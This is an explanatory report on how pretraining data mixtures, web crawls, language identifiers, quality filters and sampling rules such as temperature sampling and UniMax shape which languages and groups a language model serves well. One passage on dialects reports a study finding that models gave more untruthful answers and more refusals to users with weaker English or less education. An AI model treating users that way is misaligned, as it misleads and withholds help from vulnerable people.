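# How pretraining data mixtures determine which populations a language model serves well

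## What a data mixture is and how unequal service is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of text, and decides how much of that text is in English, Hindi or Swahili, and how much comes from web pages, books or computer code. These shares are the model's data mixture. A model generally works better in the kinds of language that appear more often in its training text, so the mixture affects how useful the model is to different groups.

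Researchers have studied this mostly for languages, which software can tell apart fairly well. They know less about dialects and countries, and a finding about a language may not hold for everyone who speaks it.

### Pretraining, tokens and loss

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Before it starts, the developer fixes a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. At every position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows more probable.

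Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Suppose a tokenizer splits "The rain has stopped" into four tokens, one per word, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/16, 1/4 and 1/4 in turn. The surprise at each token is the negative logarithm of its probability. In base 2, the surprises are 2, 4, 2 and 2 bits, which total 10 bits and average 2.5 bits per token. Researchers usually take the natural logarithm, which gives an average of 1.73. They compute loss on held-out text, meaning text kept out of training.

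### The mixture as a list of shares

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, represents the mixture as a list of weights k₁, k₂, … kₙ, one for each source. No weight is negative, and the weights sum to one. Each weight is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from that source. A developer can fix the weights for the whole run or change them in stages.

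A common default is the natural distribution, in which each language keeps its share of the collected corpus. Developers who want more text from small languages often use temperature sampling, a formula that makes the shares more equal. Mixtures can still be very lopsided. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 8% of the training tokens of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, were not English.

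Each additional training token requires more computation, which limits how much data a developer can use. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) approximates the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Once the developer has set the computing budget and the model size, D is fixed, so adding tokens for one language leaves fewer for the others.

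The same paper gives the basic scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from these two quantities:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the floor that no model can get below, because natural text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training text. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the results of real training runs; Hoffmann and colleagues used more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues rebuilt much of the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The correction did not change the form of the law or the main advice, which is to increase model size and training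 text in equal proportion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the key results hold under three different ways of counting the original models' parameters.

These constants allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. Suppose a developer has a budget of one trillion tokens and gives 98% to one language and 2% to another. Assume for now that each language follows the law on its own, with its own tokens as D. The data penalty is then about 0.086 for the large language and 0.356 for the small one. If the developer moves two percentage points, or 20 billion tokens, to the small language, its penalty falls to 0.276, while the large language's penalty rises by less than 0.001.

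This calculation is only an illustration. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants do not come from a multilingual experiment, and the calculation ignores that languages in one model compete for its parameters and also help one another. It also assumes that another 20 billion tokens of text are available in the small language. The assumption that more text brings similar returns in each language is fairly safe, at least until the text starts to repeat. Longpre and colleagues trained separate models on English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili and found nearly parallel curves.

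Equal shares of tokens also do not contain equal amounts of content. In *A Bit of a Problem*, Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024) computed the ratio of the bytes that two languages need to express the same content, which they call the byte premium, for 1,155 languages. The differences can be large. In *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) conclude from a literature review that a fixed budget of tokens or bytes therefore holds less usable material in some languages than in others. In their reading, gaps between languages rarely show that a language is inherently hard to model, and they often shrink once researchers even out text segmentation, encoding and the amount of training data.

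### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a lot of usable digital text, and a low-resource language has little. The terms are imprecise. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 80,000 papers on language technology and found 1,073 languages described as "low-resource" or something similar, with from a few hundred to more than a billion speakers. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) attributes part of the confusion to authors using the term for different things: a shortage of data and tools, a shortage of money or experts, a community's political position, or its lack of say over the technology.

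The amount of text in each language matters for a data mixture. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) sorts languages into four tiers, with workable boundaries based on each language's word count in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text that covers more than 1,000 languages.

| Tier | Words in FineWeb2 | Route that Zamir and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-low | up to 5 million | translate into English and back |
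| Low | 5 million to 2 billion | further pretraining in the language |
| Mid | 2 billion to 100 billion | light finetuning |
| High | over 100 billion | models already support it well |

They call the boundaries indicative. Most languages rank at the bottom of any such scale. Massoud and Ahmadi scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on their presence in corpora, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translated text; 73.6% scored below 10, and more than half of those scored zero. Even these scores overstate the presence of some languages, because the corpus part counts only whether a language appears in a collection, not how much of it there is.

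The number of people who speak a language is a poor predictor of how much text is available in it. Icelandic has few speakers but a strong presence on the web, while Zamir and colleagues find little text for Saraiki and Kituba, which have millions of speakers.

### Languages, dialects and countries as stand-ins for people

Developers record the language of a text far more often than anything about its writer. Linguists use more careful categories. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) define a variety of language as a population of texts delimited by who produced them (dialect), in what situation (register) and when (period). A training corpus is a sample from such a population, and often a poor one. They argue that if it contains little from a social group, we should expect the model to process that group's language less accurately.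 A large English share can hide this problem, since the figure doesn't show whose English it is.

Language is a poor stand-in for population when very different people speak the same one. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Grouping people by country can also mislead. English is an official language of Malawi, but according to Zamir and colleagues fewer than 4% of the population speaks it, so good performance in English helps few Malawians.

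Dialect is a more precise measure but still misses some differences between people. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tests models on regional Englishes with the International Corpus of English, whose contributors all have at least a high-school education, so a score on its Nigerian section reflects the written English of better-educated Nigerians. People who write in the same language may also get different answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three leading models of the time and found more inaccurate or untruthful answers and more refusals for users with weaker English, less education or an origin outside the United States. The data mixture may not be the cause, since later training can also produce this behaviour.

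Researchers keep using these stand-ins mainly because they are available. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed over 375 papers on culture and language technology, found that dataset builders rely more on coarse proxies than on concepts from social science.

### Bits per byte and tests in parallel

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer cuts the text, so it is a bad basis for comparing models with different tokenizers. Bits per byte solves this by dividing the total surprise by the length of the text in bytes. "The rain has stopped" takes up 20 bytes, so its 10 bits of surprise come to 0.5 bits per byte. In the notation of *Byte Language Models* (2026), the conversion from the usual loss is

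bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × loss / ln 2

The choice of metric can reverse a result. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) compares a Telugu-only model with a model for four South Indian languages. On Telugu, the multilingual model has better perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token), at 39.70 against 42.34, but worse bits per byte, at 0.409 against 0.373. Its perplexity is better only because its tokenizer cuts the text into pieces that are easier to predict.

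Bits per byte can also mislead when comparing languages. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) points out that in UTF-8, the standard text encoding, an English letter takes about one byte, an Arabic letter two, and a character in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, three. If a model needs 60 bits for a 100-byte English sentence and 60 bits for its 240-byte Hindi translation, it predicts the same content equally well in both languages but scores 0.60 bits per byte in English and 0.25 in Hindi.

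*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested how much this matters with 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages from a corpus with the same content in all of them. The ranking by bits per byte followed the number of bytes each language needed for that content almost perfectly (a correlation of −0.94). Counting by character, which Shani and colleagues list among their remedies, had a similar bias. The paper recommends adding up the total loss over sentences with the same meaning, without dividing by length. On BLOOM, an open multilingual model with a well-documented mixture, this total ranked the languages by their share of training text, whereas bits per byte put Chinese last although it had the second-largest share. (A Chinese character takes three bytes, but a sentence needs few characters.) The method requires good translations and several hundred sentences for a stable ranking. It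 also assumes that languages pack roughly equal information into the same message, which linguists have not settled.

Loss is an indirect measure of how well a model serves its users, who see only its answers. Held and colleagues show that loss predicts accuracy well on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in English, but they acknowledge that the link between raw loss and broad usefulness is little studied. Researchers therefore also need parallel tests, which put the same questions to a model in several languages. Poor translations make these tests less reliable, and even a well-translated question can be about a country other than the test language's own. Locally written exams avoid this and, according to *Apples to Apples?*, agree better with human preferences. But nobody has matched the difficulty of the questions across these exams, so scoring 70% on both a Korean exam and an Indonesian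 one does not mean that a model serves both groups equally well.

### Absolute and relative gaps

Even with a sound measure, the gap between two groups can be expressed as either the difference between their errors or the ratio of those errors. One can shrink while the other grows, as in this invented case.

| | Error, group A | Error, group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
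| Larger model | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 1.32 |

Both groups have fewer errors with the larger model. The gap between them narrows in absolute terms but widens in relative terms. Group A's errors fall by 50% and group B's by only 45%, so B goes from having 20% more errors than A to having 32% more.

Held and colleagues prefer the ratio because, in large models, a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in what the model can do. They use it in a relative scaling law that describes how gaps change with computing power. But the ratio can exaggerate gaps when errors are tiny. Few users would notice the difference between error rates of 1% and 0.01%, even though they differ by a factor of 100. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) therefore proposes a threshold below which ratios no longer count.

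Ratios between groups can mislead readers in two ways. If one group gets 90% of answers correct and another gets 80%, the first group's accuracy is about 1.1 times as high, but the second group gets twice as many wrong answers. With loss, the ratio also depends on the floor E. If E were 0.40 for every error in the table, the avoidable parts would be 0.60 and 0.80 for the smaller model and 0.10 and 0.26 for the larger, and the ratio between groups would rise from 1.33 to 2.6. It is safest to report both groups' scores in full.

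### What later training can change

Pretraining determines how much text in each language a model learns from and, through the tokenizer, how that text is split. Developers then usually finetune the model on a much smaller set of example conversations, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Finetuning can help a good deal with languages the model already handles. For mid-resource languages, Zamir and colleagues expect light finetuning to close most of the remaining gap on a given task. But it cannot replace missing text. For Chichewa and Māori, they had to resume pretraining with real, rewritten and machine-translated text before finetuning. The resulting models beat strong multilingual ones by about 12% on average over 12 tests. For Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, they judged even that infeasible and put a translation system in front of an English-centred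 model. Chen and colleagues also warn that narrow or biased pretraining sources may make later safety training harder. The gap in a freshly pretrained model can therefore differ from the one users meet, and Held and colleagues leave open how later training would change the gaps they measured.

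## Where the shares come from: the web, the filters and the developers

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and a language's share of it can change at every step between the page and the model. A crawler, a program that follows links, copies some of the pages people publish. Other software sorts the copies by language and deletes those it rates as junk. The developer then chooses the mixture from what remains.

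### What is online and what a crawler copies

Nobody knows exactly how much of the web is in each language. W3Techs (2026), which surveys websites, found English on 49.7% of the sites whose language it could identify, followed by Spanish at 6.1% and German at 6.0%. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at 20% of web pages, with Chinese at 19% and Hindi at 3.8%. The choice of sites may explain some of the disagreement. OBDILCI argues that lists of the most visited sites lean towards European languages, and on one such list it puts Chinese at 2.8% and Hindi at 0.75%. The result also depends on how a survey counts the versions of multilingual sites, which make up about a third of that list and come in seven languages on average.

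For language models, the text that crawlers have copied matters more than the text that exists. Many open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages run by a small foundation. Its April 2026 crawl alone holds 2.19 billion pages, according to Common Crawl (2026). The table below takes speaker numbers and page shares for the March 2026 crawl from *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models in 30 languages, and word counts from FineWeb2. The pages per 1,000 speakers are rough estimates that assume the March crawl was as large as April's.

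| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of crawled pages | Pages per 1,000 speakers | Words in FineWeb2 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | 600 | in a separate corpus |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99% | 100 | 544 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 38 | 33 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 13 | 1.9 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 2,500 | 35 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 2,200 | 1.7 |

Arabic has 37 times as many speakers as Czech but slightly fewer words in FineWeb2. Tamil has about 230 times as many speakers as Icelandic but almost the same number of words. These differences are partly related to income. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) finds that languages of wealthy countries are well represented online, while those of poorer countries are underrepresented even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

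Some of these figures are probably too low. Common Crawl labels its pages with CLD2, an older language detector that can identify 160 languages (Vaughan, 2025). *M-GATE* warns that CLD2 probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, which would include Tamil. A language's share can also be low because many of its speakers write online in another language. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but only 0.010% of crawled pages, which *M-GATE* attributes to the dominance of English on the Philippine web.

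Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) point out in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* that Persian is slightly ahead of Arabic in both W3Techs' count of websites (0.9% against 0.6%) and Common Crawl's count of pages (0.70% against 0.65%). They stress that neither figure is a count of tokens. They also note that a language can have plenty of web text and still lack whole kinds of writing. A Persian corpus can consist mostly of news, blogs and web pages, with few clinical notes or contracts and little private conversation or regional usage.

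Common Crawl's staff consider English overrepresented and ask volunteers for web addresses for content in other languages. By the time of Vaughan's report, 67 people had helped add over 4,700 addresses, which is few compared with the billions of pages in a crawl.

### Sorting pages by language

A language identifier is a small program that reads a page and returns the most likely language with a confidence score. If it has no label for a language, it either loses the text or labels it as another language. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) chose GlotLID, an identifier with about 1,880 labels, for *FineWeb2*. The identifier they used for FineWeb, their earlier English corpus, has 176.

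The builders of a corpus must also decide how confident the identifier has to be. Penedo and colleagues trained test models in nine languages on pages kept at different thresholds, and arrived at this rule for each language:

threshold = max(0.3, min(0.9, median score − standard deviation))

Arabic and Russian did best with confidence thresholds above 0.8, because the language identifier usually gives their pages high scores. Swahili did best with a threshold of around 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili.

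Rare languages also have the problem that even a low rate of identification errors can fill their corpora with pages in other languages. Suppose that 100 pages in a million are in a small language, and that the identifier finds all of them but also gives that label to 0.1% of the other pages. This adds about 1,000 wrong pages, so 91% of the resulting corpus is in other languages. Penedo and colleagues found real cases above 90%, typically where a small language has a large, closely related neighbour. To filter out the wrong pages, they listed words that are common in each small language and rare elsewhere. In roughly a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained no word from the list, and for these languages they deleted most such documents. In a manual check of three languages, the proportion of correctly labelled pages rose by almost 30% for some.

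The cleaning did not catch everything. Middle High German, a medieval language, is among the 80 largest languages in FineWeb2. It has 506 million words, nearly as many as Swahili's 570 million, and most of the text labelled Middle High German is surely mislabelled.

Other corpora have similar errors. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a European collection of about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. Native or fluent speakers inspected samples in 23 of them. Most languages had few labelling errors, but 66% to 75% of the documents labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian. Of those labelled Asturian, 19% to 31% were in another language, often Spanish.

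The usual tests make language identifiers look better than they are. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers, mostly native speakers who work in language technology, label web text in 109 languages, and then tested eight identifiers on it. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed pages and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. GlotLID averaged 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences in the languages it covers, but 68.6 on web text. A large language model is not an easy substitute. On combined test data for African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6, and GPT-5 costs far more to run. For rare languages, the drop on web text may be even larger than these scores suggest, because the volunteers could only label pages that an existing identifier had found.

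The results are weak partly because, for many languages, the only text available for training a language identifier is religious. An identifier trained on Bible translations is good at finding other religious text, and GlotLID does tend to select such text from the web.

### What remains in an open corpus

FineWeb2 draws on 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to April 2024 and holds about 5 billion documents. Penedo and colleagues count 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of these have at least 10,000 documents. About a third of all the combinations have 100 documents or fewer, while Russian has 589 billion words.

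The small corpora also draw on a narrow range of sources. In 70% of the 1,868 combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Oepen and colleagues likewise found up to 25 languages, many of them African, in which biblical sites supply more than half of the documents. Governments are another prominent source. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 6.8% of the Khmer pages, but only 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese ones. China and Russia publish a great deal of state media, but there is far more other writing in Chinese and Russian. A model can therefore learn a small language largely from scripture translations and state media, whose prose may differ a good deal from how most speakers write.

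Even the English share of a web corpus depends on who built it. Oepen and colleagues counted four collections with the same tokenizer:

| Collection | English tokens | Other tokens | English share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb and FineWeb2 | 17 trillion | 4.9 trillion | 78% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 16 trillion | 13 trillion | 55% |
| MADLAD-400 | 1.7 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 38% |
| HPLT 2.0 | 3.9 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 35% |

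The treatment of duplicates probably explains part of the spread. Web archives contain many copies of the same page. In FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies across all the snapshots of a language. In the English FineWeb they had done so only within each snapshot, so a page that stayed online for years could count many times. HPLT 3.0 has a similar imbalance because its builders removed duplicates across the whole collection for every language except English, Russian and Chinese, which they exempted to save computation. English made up about 40% of the documents that Penedo and colleagues started with, and ended up with 78% of the tokens. A developer who uses the natural distribution is therefore still choosing a mixture shaped by several technical decisions.

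### How filters select people

After sorting pages by language, corpus builders try to remove spam, menus and gibberish. Some filters apply simple rules, such as a limit on repeated words. Others are classifiers, which learn from examples of good text and score every page by how closely it resembles them. Because people of different regions, classes and ethnic groups write differently, a filter can remove more of some groups' writing than of others'.

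Early studies of English text found that filters keep some groups' writing more often than others'. The best-known, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), applied the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to US high-school newspapers. Papers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. *AboutMe* (2024) ran ten filters over millions of web pages on which people or organisations describe themselves. Some of the quality classifiers in effect filtered by topic, and English language identification failed to recognise some English from particular parts of the world.

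Blocklists are cruder filters. C4, a widely used English corpus from Google, left out every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that this removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language, the variety that many Black Americans use. Deas, Vente and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Data Caricatures* (2025). Based on their counts, the blocklist removes about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier labels as African American Language. It also changes which features of the variety remain. Omitting a form of "to be", as in "he running", is the most common feature before filtering but is much less common afterwards.

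These counts are rough because the classifier often errs. Native speakers who checked a sample found features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts, even in the score band where the classifier was most accurate. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The real share is therefore probably even smaller than the reported one, which was below 0.2% of documents in all 12 corpora. Deas and colleagues also judged that more than a quarter of such texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to imitate and may reinforce harmful stereotypes.

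Newer filters have not removed the problem. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American Language. African American Language made up 0.03% of documents in FineWeb but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the strictest corpus they compared, which keeps only pages with high educational value. Some loss is expected because few people write textbooks in African American Language, but a model trained mainly on such a corpus will have very little of it in its training data.

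In 2025 and 2026 researchers extended this kind of filtering to other languages. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) trained small programs to score educational value and, in tests on 13 languages, produced better training data than FineWeb2's rules. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) lists several similar systems. FineWeb2-HQ has a separate classifier for each of 20 languages, and MuRating uses machine translation to extend English quality judgements to a total of 17 languages. A later classifier covers more than 100. The 2026 paper notes that current methods either need good text in the language already or have not been tested beyond high-resource languages.

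Researchers usually judge these filters by how well models trained on the remaining text score on academic exams. The filters do raise these scores, but the scores do not show whose writing was discarded. Nobody seems to have repeated the newspaper experiment for, say, rural and urban Hindi. One can reasonably suspect a similar bias there, but the evidence comes from English, mostly American English.

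Strict filtering also does more harm in languages with less text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trained models on 103 billion tokens of filtered text from FineWeb2, in most cases using each token at most twice. But keeping only the best 10% of the Arabic text meant repeating it ten times to fill the run, and keeping 20% meant repeating it five times. Arabic is among the 15 largest languages in the corpus, and a filter this strict would leave almost no text in most of the corpus's other languages.

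### What developers choose and what they disclose

Developers can train on language shares that differ from those in the corpus. Many use temperature sampling to raise the share of languages with little data. But Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* that developers also often increase the English share to protect performance in English, which many applications use.

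Few developers publish enough to check. The table gives what four of them state in their model reports and announcements.

| Model | Languages named by the developer | Training tokens | Share outside English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | 8 supported | about 15 trillion | 8% |
| Apertus (Swiss universities, 2025) | over 1,800 in training | 15 trillion | about 40% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | 119, including dialects | 36 trillion | not published |
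| Gemma 3 (Google, 2025) | over 140 | up to 14 trillion | not published |

Llama 3 is now an old model, but it is one of the few from a large company with a published figure for the share of training data in languages other than English, which was 8%. The other 92% included code and mathematics, which Meta counted separately, as well as English prose. Llama 3 was trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens of text in other languages, compared with about 6 trillion for Apertus.

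The number of languages a model covers is a poor guide to how much training each received. Apertus took much of its multilingual text from FineWeb2, where hundreds of languages have no more than 100 documents. A model can accurately be described as covering such a language even if it was trained on fewer pages than a novel contains. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 may well have had ample text in most of their languages, but a list of languages cannot confirm it.

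A language can also count as "supported" because of work done after pretraining. *M-GATE* puts Korean and Arabic in its top tier, although both have a smaller share of Common Crawl than Czech or Indonesian, because every major laboratory gives them dedicated training and testing after pretraining. Judging by web share alone would underestimate how well models handle them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published no language shares for the flagship models they released in 2024 and 2025. Outsiders can test how well these models work in Tamil but cannot tell whether a poor result comes from too little Tamil text, the filters or something later in training.

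Under the EU's AI Act, companies that place a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) asks for the data's overall size in broad bands and a general description of its languages, but not for each language's share. The template mainly serves other purposes. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it should help copyright holders learn what kinds of content a company used, and companies may add further information voluntarily. A company can therefore comply by listing Tamil without revealing whether a thousand or a billion words of it were in the training data.

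## Sampling rules that raise small languages' share

Under the natural distribution, most languages get almost no training tokens. To change this, a developer needs a rule that converts corpus sizes into shares of the mixture. Published work mostly uses either temperature sampling, which shrinks the differences between languages' shares, or UniMax, which splits the training budget evenly but limits the number of passes over any one language's text. Under both rules, the extra tokens for small languages come out of the large languages' share, and the smallest corpora soon start to repeat.

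### Temperature sampling

Let p_l be the natural share of language l. Temperature sampling replaces it with

q_l = p_l^(1/τ) / Σ p_k^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all languages and makes the new shares add up to one. A temperature τ of 1 leaves the natural distribution unchanged, and as τ rises the shares approach equality. A language with 1,000 times as much text as another gets 1,000^(1/τ) times as many training tokens, which is about 8 times as many at τ = 3.3. Some papers report the exponent 1/τ instead, so an exponent of 0.3 means a temperature of about 3.3.

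Suppose three languages have corpora of 1,000 billion, 10 billion and 1 billion tokens, and the developer has enough compute to train on 100 billion. At τ = 3.3, the sizes in billions raised to the power 1/3.3 are 8.1, 2.0 and 1.0, which add up to 11.1. Dividing each by that total gives shares of 73%, 18% and 9%. The smallest language gets 9 billion tokens, so training goes through its whole corpus nine times. The largest gets 73 billion, about 7% of its corpus.

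Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UNIMAX*, list the temperatures of five earlier multilingual models. The table applies them to the same three corpora.

| Temperature | Models that used it | Largest corpus | Middle corpus | Smallest corpus | Epochs of the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (natural) | none of the five | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 1.43 | mBERT, XLM-E | 95.4% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 0.8 |
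| 2 | XLM | 88.4% | 8.8% | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| 3.33 | XLM-R, mT5 | 73% | 18% | 9% | 9 |
| no limit (equal shares) | none of the five | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33 |

These models date from 2019 to 2022, and their developers chose the temperature largely by rule of thumb. According to Chung and colleagues, earlier comparisons of temperatures had used models of at most one billion parameters.

The formula's main weakness is that it leaves out the training budget. If the developer in the example trains on one trillion tokens instead of 100 billion, the shares stay the same, but the model trains on the smallest corpus 90 times. Real corpora are even more unequal. In mC4, Google's multilingual web corpus, English has about 9.7 trillion characters, over 92,000 times as many as Yoruba, the smallest language. A model trained with mT5's temperature and a budget of a trillion tokens would repeat the smallest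 languages' text more than 100 times.

So much repetition can cause overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. Chung and colleagues add that it raises the risk of the model memorising private information and uses computation that could have gone to text the model hasn't seen. A lower temperature would reduce the repetition, but it would also shift tokens from middle-sized languages back to the largest ones. There may be no temperature that suits both the middle-sized and the smallest languages.

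The rule often affects a language twice, because developers also choose how much text from each language to use in building the tokenizer. When Chung and colleagues built tokenizers from more even mixtures, scripts such as Devanagari got more of the vocabulary and the Latin script got less. If a developer uses different shares for the tokenizer and for training, the model may train on a lot of text in a language but split that text into poorly chosen tokens.

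### UniMax

Chung and colleagues designed UniMax to control repetition directly. The developer sets a total budget and a maximum number of epochs, and the algorithm then goes through the languages from the smallest corpus to the largest. With the same three corpora, a budget of 100 billion tokens and a cap of four epochs, it works like this:

1. An equal split would give each language 33.3 billion tokens. Four epochs of the smallest corpus come to only 4 billion, so that language gets 4 billion, and 96 billion remain.
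2. An equal split of the remainder would give the other two languages 48 billion each. Four epochs of the middle corpus come to 40 billion, so that language gets 40 billion, and 56 billion remain.
3. The largest language gets the remaining 56 billion, far below its cap.

UniMax gives the middle language 40 billion tokens, compared with 18 billion under temperature sampling at τ = 3.3, but gives the smallest language only 4 billion, compared with 9 billion, so it doesn't always favour the smallest languages. Its shares also change with the budget. With a trillion tokens, the same cap gives the three languages 956, 40 and 4 billion, much closer to the natural distribution.

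To test the rule, Chung and colleagues pretrained models of up to 13 billion parameters on 101 languages, six of them also in Latin transcription. They compared UniMax, capped at one epoch, with the natural distribution and temperature sampling at τ = 3.33. They then finetuned each model on TyDi QA, which has questions written by native speakers of nine languages, and on translation between six languages. UniMax had the best average on both tasks at all three model sizes. On TyDi QA, the natural distribution did better than UniMax only for higher-resource languages in the larger models.

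English scores on TyDi QA differed by only about 1% between the natural distribution, which gave English 47.7% of the training, and UniMax, which gave it about 1%. Chung and colleagues attribute this small difference to cross-lingual transfer, meaning that English benefited from training on other languages. Finetuning may also have hidden part of the effect, since it trained every model on the task in English.

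Their experiments also show why earlier work may have missed overfitting. At τ = 3.33, the smallest of the three models showed no obvious overfitting on Yoruba, the middle one showed a little, and the largest showed a lot. In a run four times as long, even the smallest began to overfit after around 300,000 steps. The smallest model's average TyDi QA scores in that longer run were close: 81.2 with the natural distribution, 82.8 with τ = 3.33 and 83.1 with UniMax.

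These were encoder-decoder models, which learn to fill in missing stretches of text. Most current language models only continue text, and the evidence for UniMax is weaker for them. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, trained models of this second kind with 8 billion parameters on 300 billion multilingual tokens. UniMax beat a version of temperature sampling by 58.24 to 58.11 on a test of everyday reasoning and by 18.11 to 17.86 on TyDi QA, but these margins are too small to be strong evidence.

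*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reports the opposite result. The developers tried temperature sampling and UniMax, and both substantially harmed high-resource languages. In one such language, perplexity (lower is better) was 7.47 at τ = 1.43, 8.42 at τ = 3.33, and 8.68 with UniMax and a cap of six epochs. A low-resource language did best at the higher temperature, with 3.22 against 3.55 at the lower one, and worst with UniMax, at 3.87. UniMax had the worst perplexity of the three in all seven languages shown. The developers measured prediction directly, without finetuning on a task, so their test may have been more sensitive to lost training text.

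Giving languages equal weight also gives their speakers unequal weight. Longpre and colleagues used UniMax shares for the 420 languages in their multilingual models. English got 5%, and about 50 other languages, including both Chinese and Icelandic, got 1.42% each. Swahili got 0.72% and Yoruba 0.06%, because their corpora reached the cap. Chung and colleagues suggest exploring rules that count each speaker equally. The best shares depend on whether the developer aims to treat languages or speakers equally. Either kind of rule can raise a dialect's share only if the developer has first separated its text from the rest of the language.

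### What repeated text is worth

A model learns less from a text each time it rereads it. ATLAS, the scaling law that Longpre and colleagues developed, includes this effect through a saturation function. It converts D, the number of tokens the model reads in a language, into an effective number S, given the U different tokens that exist:

S = D, if D is at most U

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ], if D is larger than U

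D/U is the number of epochs. The constant λ sets how quickly repetition loses value. S cannot exceed U × (1 + 1/λ), however many times the model trains on the text.

Longpre and colleagues do not report their fitted value of λ. For illustration, suppose it is 0.1 and a language has 1 billion tokens. Four epochs are equivalent to 3.6 billion fresh tokens, nine to 6.5 billion and twenty to 9.5 billion. No number of epochs is equivalent to more than 11 billion. Going from nine epochs to 90, as in the trillion-token example, would use 81 billion more training tokens but add the equivalent of only 4.5 billion fresh ones.

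The corpus used in experiments with Hindi and Swahili has 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili. Models for these two languages had to train on the same text many times, and additional computation then improved them less than it improved models for larger languages.

How many epochs are worthwhile depends on what else is in the mixture. The common rule of thumb of stopping at about four comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who repeated an entire training set. They found almost no loss of quality up to four epochs, useful gains until roughly 16 and none beyond about 40. A small language in a multilingual model differs because only its own part of the mixture repeats.

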